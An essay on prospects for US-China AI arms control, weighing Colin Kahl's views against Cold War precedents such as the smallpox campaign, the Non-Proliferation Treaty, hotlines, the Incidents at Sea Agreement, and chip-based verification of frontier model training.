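The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that the decision whether to use nuclear weapons comes at the end of a long process involving many connected systems. Leaders sometimes have days or weeks to decide, but they may have only minutes if they plan to launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land. An AI system can influence every earlier step by selecting which signals analysts see, estimating what the enemy intends and suggesting a response. The Arms Control Association's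 *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* reports that China, Russia and the United States are installing such tools in their conventional and nuclear command systems. It warns that leaders may end up "more trapped by AI advice than empowered" in a crisis.

In November 2026, Bessent described a broader understanding under which humans would always take part in military decisions made with AI. That would not solve this problem either, because the president took part in the Taiwan example. Governments and experts also disagree about what "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control" mean, according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), so two governments could endorse the same phrase and design very different systems.

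Kahl has suggested a more demanding test, although he was discussing conventional weapons at the time. The test is how confident people are that a system will act as they intended, and whether they are comfortable with the legal and moral consequences. He gave Chivvis the example of an American missile that can circle after launch until an enemy radar switches on, and then attack it without further instructions. He accepts this because people have good reason to trust the missile's sensor.

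This test is much harder to apply to nuclear warning. An air force can fire a missile at practice targets many times and count the failures, but nobody has data from real nuclear attacks to test a warning system against, and simulated attacks may leave out whatever would fool it. Participants in the workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to use more AI in nuclear command systems. The criteria Kahl and his co-authors recommended would help fill this gap on the American side.

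The two governments could discuss the problem without revealing how their systems work. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests that either country share its analysis of particular military systems, especially those that use AI, and the risks it sees in them. The other could then comment or correct mistaken assumptions. In the Taiwan example, Washington would have benefited from already knowing how China would interpret a conventional attack on DF-26 launchers. But China may prefer to leave this unclear, because the uncertainty could discourage an attack.

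*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, is skeptical that the nuclear statement can lead to much more. It calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", the only military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. This is a serious objection to any plan to ban AI from targeting or military advice. It is a weaker objection to Kahl's agenda, because he mostly wants the governments to exchange information and agree on how people should supervise AI, and they can do both while still using it.

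## What Cold War arms control can and cannot teach

Kahl bases his case for talking to a rival partly on history. At a public event in November 2022, while he was still at the Pentagon, he said that Americans were "out of practice" at managing nuclear danger and needed to relearn what they knew in the Cold War. According to the transcript, the Brookings Institution's *The 2022 National Defense Strategy* (2022), he also saw differences from that period. The United States would soon face two nuclear peers, Russia and China, instead of one, and an attack in space or cyberspace could turn a war nuclear by crossing a threshold nobody knew was there. Kahl was talking about deterrence then, but he has since used the same history to argue for AI talks.

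Kahl told Chivvis that the United States and the Soviet Union had worked together on eradicating smallpox and on the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they had "a shared interest, a shared fate". In their summary of the five races, Kahl and Mitre wrote that the two superpowers had also built guardrails around their nuclear competition. Kahl mentioned each precedent only briefly and did not examine how well it fits AI.

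### Smallpox and the spread of nuclear weapons

In 1958 a Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox. An American, Donald Henderson, ran the campaign from 1967. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States sent money and specialists. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The virus infected only humans, so it could not survive once enough people were immune. Neither superpower gave up any military or commercial advantage by helping.

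Sharing tests for dangerous biological knowledge could be similar to the smallpox campaign. Sharing methods of controlling models is less similar, because those methods can also make a model a better product. The campaign also built less trust than Kahl's remark might suggest. Soviet military scientists were preparing the virus as a weapon while Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is closer to arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967, with the article on inspections left blank. Under the final treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and in return they could get help with peaceful nuclear technology. The countries that already had nuclear weapons promised only to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The two superpowers could agree because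 both feared a world with many nuclear states, and the Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons.

The treaty therefore mainly restrained third parties, while the rivals kept building weapons. Kahl did not make this point, but it makes the treaty a reasonable model for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals, and a poor one for limiting what the United States and China build.

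Nuclear nonproliferation has problems even as a model for restraining others. A country that wants a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, whereas a trained AI model is a file that anyone can copy. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that almost all of China's models are open source, so users can download and change them without the developer's knowledge. They warn that Beijing would see American pressure to restrict these models as an attempt to hold back its industry.

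In 1968, both superpowers also had the weapons they wanted to deny to others, whereas the United States now uses export controls to deny the best technology to a group of countries that includes China. Beijing may be slow to help keep that technology from others while Washington is trying to keep it from China.

### Hotlines and rules at sea

Kahl seems to use "guardrails" mostly to mean ways to stop a confrontation from getting out of hand. In July 2023, in his last week at the Pentagon, he told an audience at Chatham House in London that Washington wanted guardrails so that the competition would not "inadvertently spiral". His example was crisis communication, meaning channels such as hotlines that rivals can use quickly during an incident.

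The best-known hotline was a response to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. They chose a teleprinter because written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain why American warships were moving, so that Moscow would not mistake the movement for an attack.

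The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after their ships and aircraft had harassed each other for years. In 1967 an American destroyer had collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The agreement banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and required ships shadowing others to keep a safe distance. Naval officers from the two countries met every year to review what had gone wrong. Neither country had to give up any ships. Serious incidents became rarer, and in 1973 the two fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during another Middle East war without a major collision. The rules did not always hold, and in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea.

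The United States and China signed their own maritime agreement in 1998. It set up regular consultations on safety at sea and in the air but contained no rules of conduct like those of 1972. The two militaries added voluntary rules in 2014, but dangerous encounters continued, including with American allies. Kahl told the Brookings audience that in May 2022 a Chinese fighter flew in front of an Australian reconnaissance plane and released flares and chaff into its engine. When other governments complained about such incidents, he said, Beijing told them not to come so close to China.

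Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have worked badly in emergencies. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days, according to War on the Rocks, a national security magazine. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, Chinese officials did not answer calls for 12 hours, according to the same magazine, or 24 hours, according to Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii.

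A telephone link between the two defense ministries opened in 2008 but did not solve the problem. When Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in March 2009, the Americans called and "it just rang", a former Navy adviser recalled in a news story carried by Setopati. David Sedney, who had negotiated the system for the Pentagon, said in the same story that the Chinese did answer test calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried the hotline, but his Chinese counterpart declined to talk. Beijing said Washington had "failed to create a proper atmosphere", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023).

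Kahl dealt with this problem in office in August 2022, when Beijing cut off several military contacts, including the maritime consultations, because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. He responded that "mature responsible nuclear powers" do not cut off contacts when tensions are high, because doing so makes misperception and miscalculation more likely, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2022). He also said Beijing had shown no willingness to hold sustained talks on strategic stability or arms control.

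By April 2023, Kahl thought Beijing was resisting crisis communications because Chinese officials seemed to think they would be "an excuse for the United States to create more crises", as he put it in an interview quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon* (2023). At Chatham House he compared this concern to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. He said Beijing had "serially pushed us off", and that its own solution to crises was for the Americans to leave the western Pacific.

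Kahl was describing his opponents' thinking, but others gave similar accounts. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told the Washington Examiner that Kahl's account matched what Cooper had heard directly from the Chinese government. Rear Admiral Mike Studeman also thought Beijing saw the hotline as an American "safety net", according to Breaking Defense's *Why a US Navy admiral says China won't pick up the military hotline* (2023).

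This position makes some sense for China. If it wants American ships to stay away from its coast, the danger of a clash works in its favor. The Soviet Union had less reason to think this way in 1972, because its navy was growing and sailing close to American and allied forces around the world. China's navy is now going farther from home too, which may give Beijing more interest in rules. Contacts resumed after Biden and Xi met in Woodside in November 2023, and the maritime consultations restarted the following spring.

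The moral hazard argument should matter less for the AI incident channel that the two governments agreed on in 2026. Washington patrols near the Chinese coast deliberately, to assert its rights, but AI accidents are unintended, so a hotline is unlikely to encourage more of them. The channel would be most useful in a crisis, such as an AI system shutting down a port in Taiwan during a military standoff when neither government knows who launched it. But Beijing has tended not to answer during crises. The naval talks of the 1970s suggest that officials should use such a channel routinely, for minor incidents, so that they already know each other when a major one happens.

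### What inspectors can count

One advantage of the naval agreement was that each side could see whether the other was following it. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest a similar agreement for uncrewed vessels. It could cover how armed autonomous ships behave near other ships and how they signal that they are about to use force. Nobody would need to inspect a ship's software to tell that it had broken the rules by coming too close.

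Kahl doubts that arms control will transfer to AI mainly because most uses of AI are not out in the open. One can "count bombers on a runway" or missiles in a field, he told Chivvis, but verifying that the other side is keeping an agreement is much harder for a technology that will be "laced into everything".

Cold War negotiators chose what to limit partly by what they could see. In the first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, the two sides froze the number of missile launchers, because satellites could photograph silos and spot new submarines, but did not limit the warheads inside the missiles. Lamberth and Scharre note that several later treaties banned or limited whole classes of missile, even though the worry was nuclear warheads, because limiting only nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to check.

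An AI-guided missile can look identical to an ordinary one. Inspectors could examine its software, but the owner could install a different version after they left, much faster than it could build another missile. The commitment by Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is also hard to verify, because neither country can see inside the other's command system.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, describe a trade-off in inspection, where the openness that proves compliance "might also reveal vulnerabilities" to a rival. An inspector who counts bombers on a runway learns little about how to shoot one down. But if Chinese inspectors tested an American missile warning system to confirm that it could not order a launch, they might also learn which decoys fool it. The danger is greater with a frontier model, since an inspector with full access could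 steal it. Lamberth and Scharre hope that new methods will one day let inspectors verify what software does without seeing the software itself.

### Counting chips instead

The best reply to Kahl is that an agreement could be limited to the training of the most capable models, which takes huge numbers of specialized chips in data centers that use as much electricity as a city. Few companies can make these chips or the machines that produce them. Kahl himself counted chips when he told Chivvis that Huawei was far behind Nvidia, so at least some AI hardware can be counted.

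Inspectors would need to know what chips are being used for as well as where they are, because the same data center can be used to train a new model or to run an existing one for customers. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed a way for inspectors to tell the difference. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the company would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check whether the snapshots matched the record. They could do this on computers that both sides trusted, without taking the model away. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

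This is a serious answer to the trade-off, but much of the technology still needs work, and the approach has other weaknesses. One is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to reach a given level on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a job that took 16,000 chips would take only 1,000 three years later. Any limit would have to keep falling, and eventually it would cover computers that are easy to hide.

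Chips are a much weaker point of control once someone has trained a model, because running it takes far less computing power than training it. Models also leak. Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA language model in 2023, but someone soon posted it online. Smuggling already happens too, and Kahl suspects that Huawei used it to obtain key parts of its best chips from Taiwan.

Beijing would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed putting location tracking in exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips could be secretly tracked or shut down. Nvidia denied that they could. Chinese officials would probably be at least as suspicious of devices openly meant for inspection.

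The two governments would then have to agree on numerical limits. By Kahl's figures, the United States controls about five times as much high-end computing power as China. An equal limit would take away most of the American lead, while a limit in proportion to what each side has now would make China's disadvantage permanent.

Monitoring chips therefore addresses only part of Kahl's objection. It could help track the training of frontier models, and so help with the risk of losing control of them. It would do little about AI in missile warning or military planning, because those systems can run on far fewer chips.

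### Whether either side would slow down

Even perfect verification would not make the two governments want a limit. Kahl doubts that either would slow its companies down, because both think so much depends on being at the frontier of AI. Lamberth and Scharre's history of arms control supports him. They find that it succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Governments have largely given up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far more terrible.

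Kahl expects only a serious incident to slow the AI race, and he thought a catastrophic cyberattack would be "a galvanizing moment". The Cuban missile crisis is some evidence for this. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But the arms race did not slow, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up with the United States in long-range missiles. If AI follows the same pattern, a disaster might lead to better communication and a few narrow bans while laboratories continue developing the technology. It could also make the race worse if each government blamed the other.

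### How much to ask for

People who support US-China talks on AI disagree about whether the two governments should sign anything. *AI Dialogue with China*, published before the May 2026 summit by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, favors talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels but opposes binding limits. It cites two treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the main naval powers' battleships, but Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave and then built without restraint. The Soviet Union promised to give up germ weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built an enormous program.

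The naval treaty is the weaker example. R Street says both failed because compliance was hard to verify and countries had little to lose by cheating, but battleships are hard to hide, and Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving. Many Japanese officers also resented the treaty for allowing Japan only three-fifths of the American tonnage. The treaty is a better warning about unequal limits, such as a limit on chips that would lock in the American lead.

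The biological weapons case is much closer to AI. The convention had no inspections, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look like one that makes vaccines. Still, Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 because he thought the United States did not need them, so the country gave up little by signing the treaty. A country can fairly safely promise to do what it would do anyway, even if the other side cheats.

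MacCarthy and Schonander want even less bargaining. They propose regular meetings where technical experts share how they test models and reduce risks, without either side making its safety measures depend on the other's. Their model is the nuclear commitment in Lima. They argue that each government already thought it wise to keep humans in control, so the two only had to negotiate when and how to say so. This approach avoids the verification problem, because a country gains nothing by pretending to take a precaution that it wants for itself. But it cannot help with precautions that a country would take only if its rival did the same, most obviously slowing down.

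Others, including the Center for American Progress, think the talks should deal with that. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander criticize, wants agreements that put some limits on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, went furthest. In late 2025 its researchers drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computing power used to train AI and track chips to enforce the cap.

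Kahl's position is closer to MacCarthy and Schonander's. He did not propose any limit on AI development to Chivvis, and the information sharing he and Mitre suggested is similar to MacCarthy and Schonander's technical exchange. But he would let official talks cover more than AI. He does not oppose arms control in general, and in August 2022 he said Washington was open to arms control talks with Beijing. The two governments held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, their first in nearly five years, but the talks produced no specific results, according to Marianas Variety's *US urges discussions with China on practical nuclear risk reduction steps*.

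Modest talks may still lead to limits later. Lamberth and Scharre observe that American and Soviet agreements on strategic weapons made further ones easier, and MacCarthy and Schonander accept that the dialogue might eventually cover red lines once there is some trust. But this can be slow. Almost nine years passed between the hotline agreement and the first limits on strategic missiles, and in November 2025 Kahl thought that loss of control could be a serious concern within five years.
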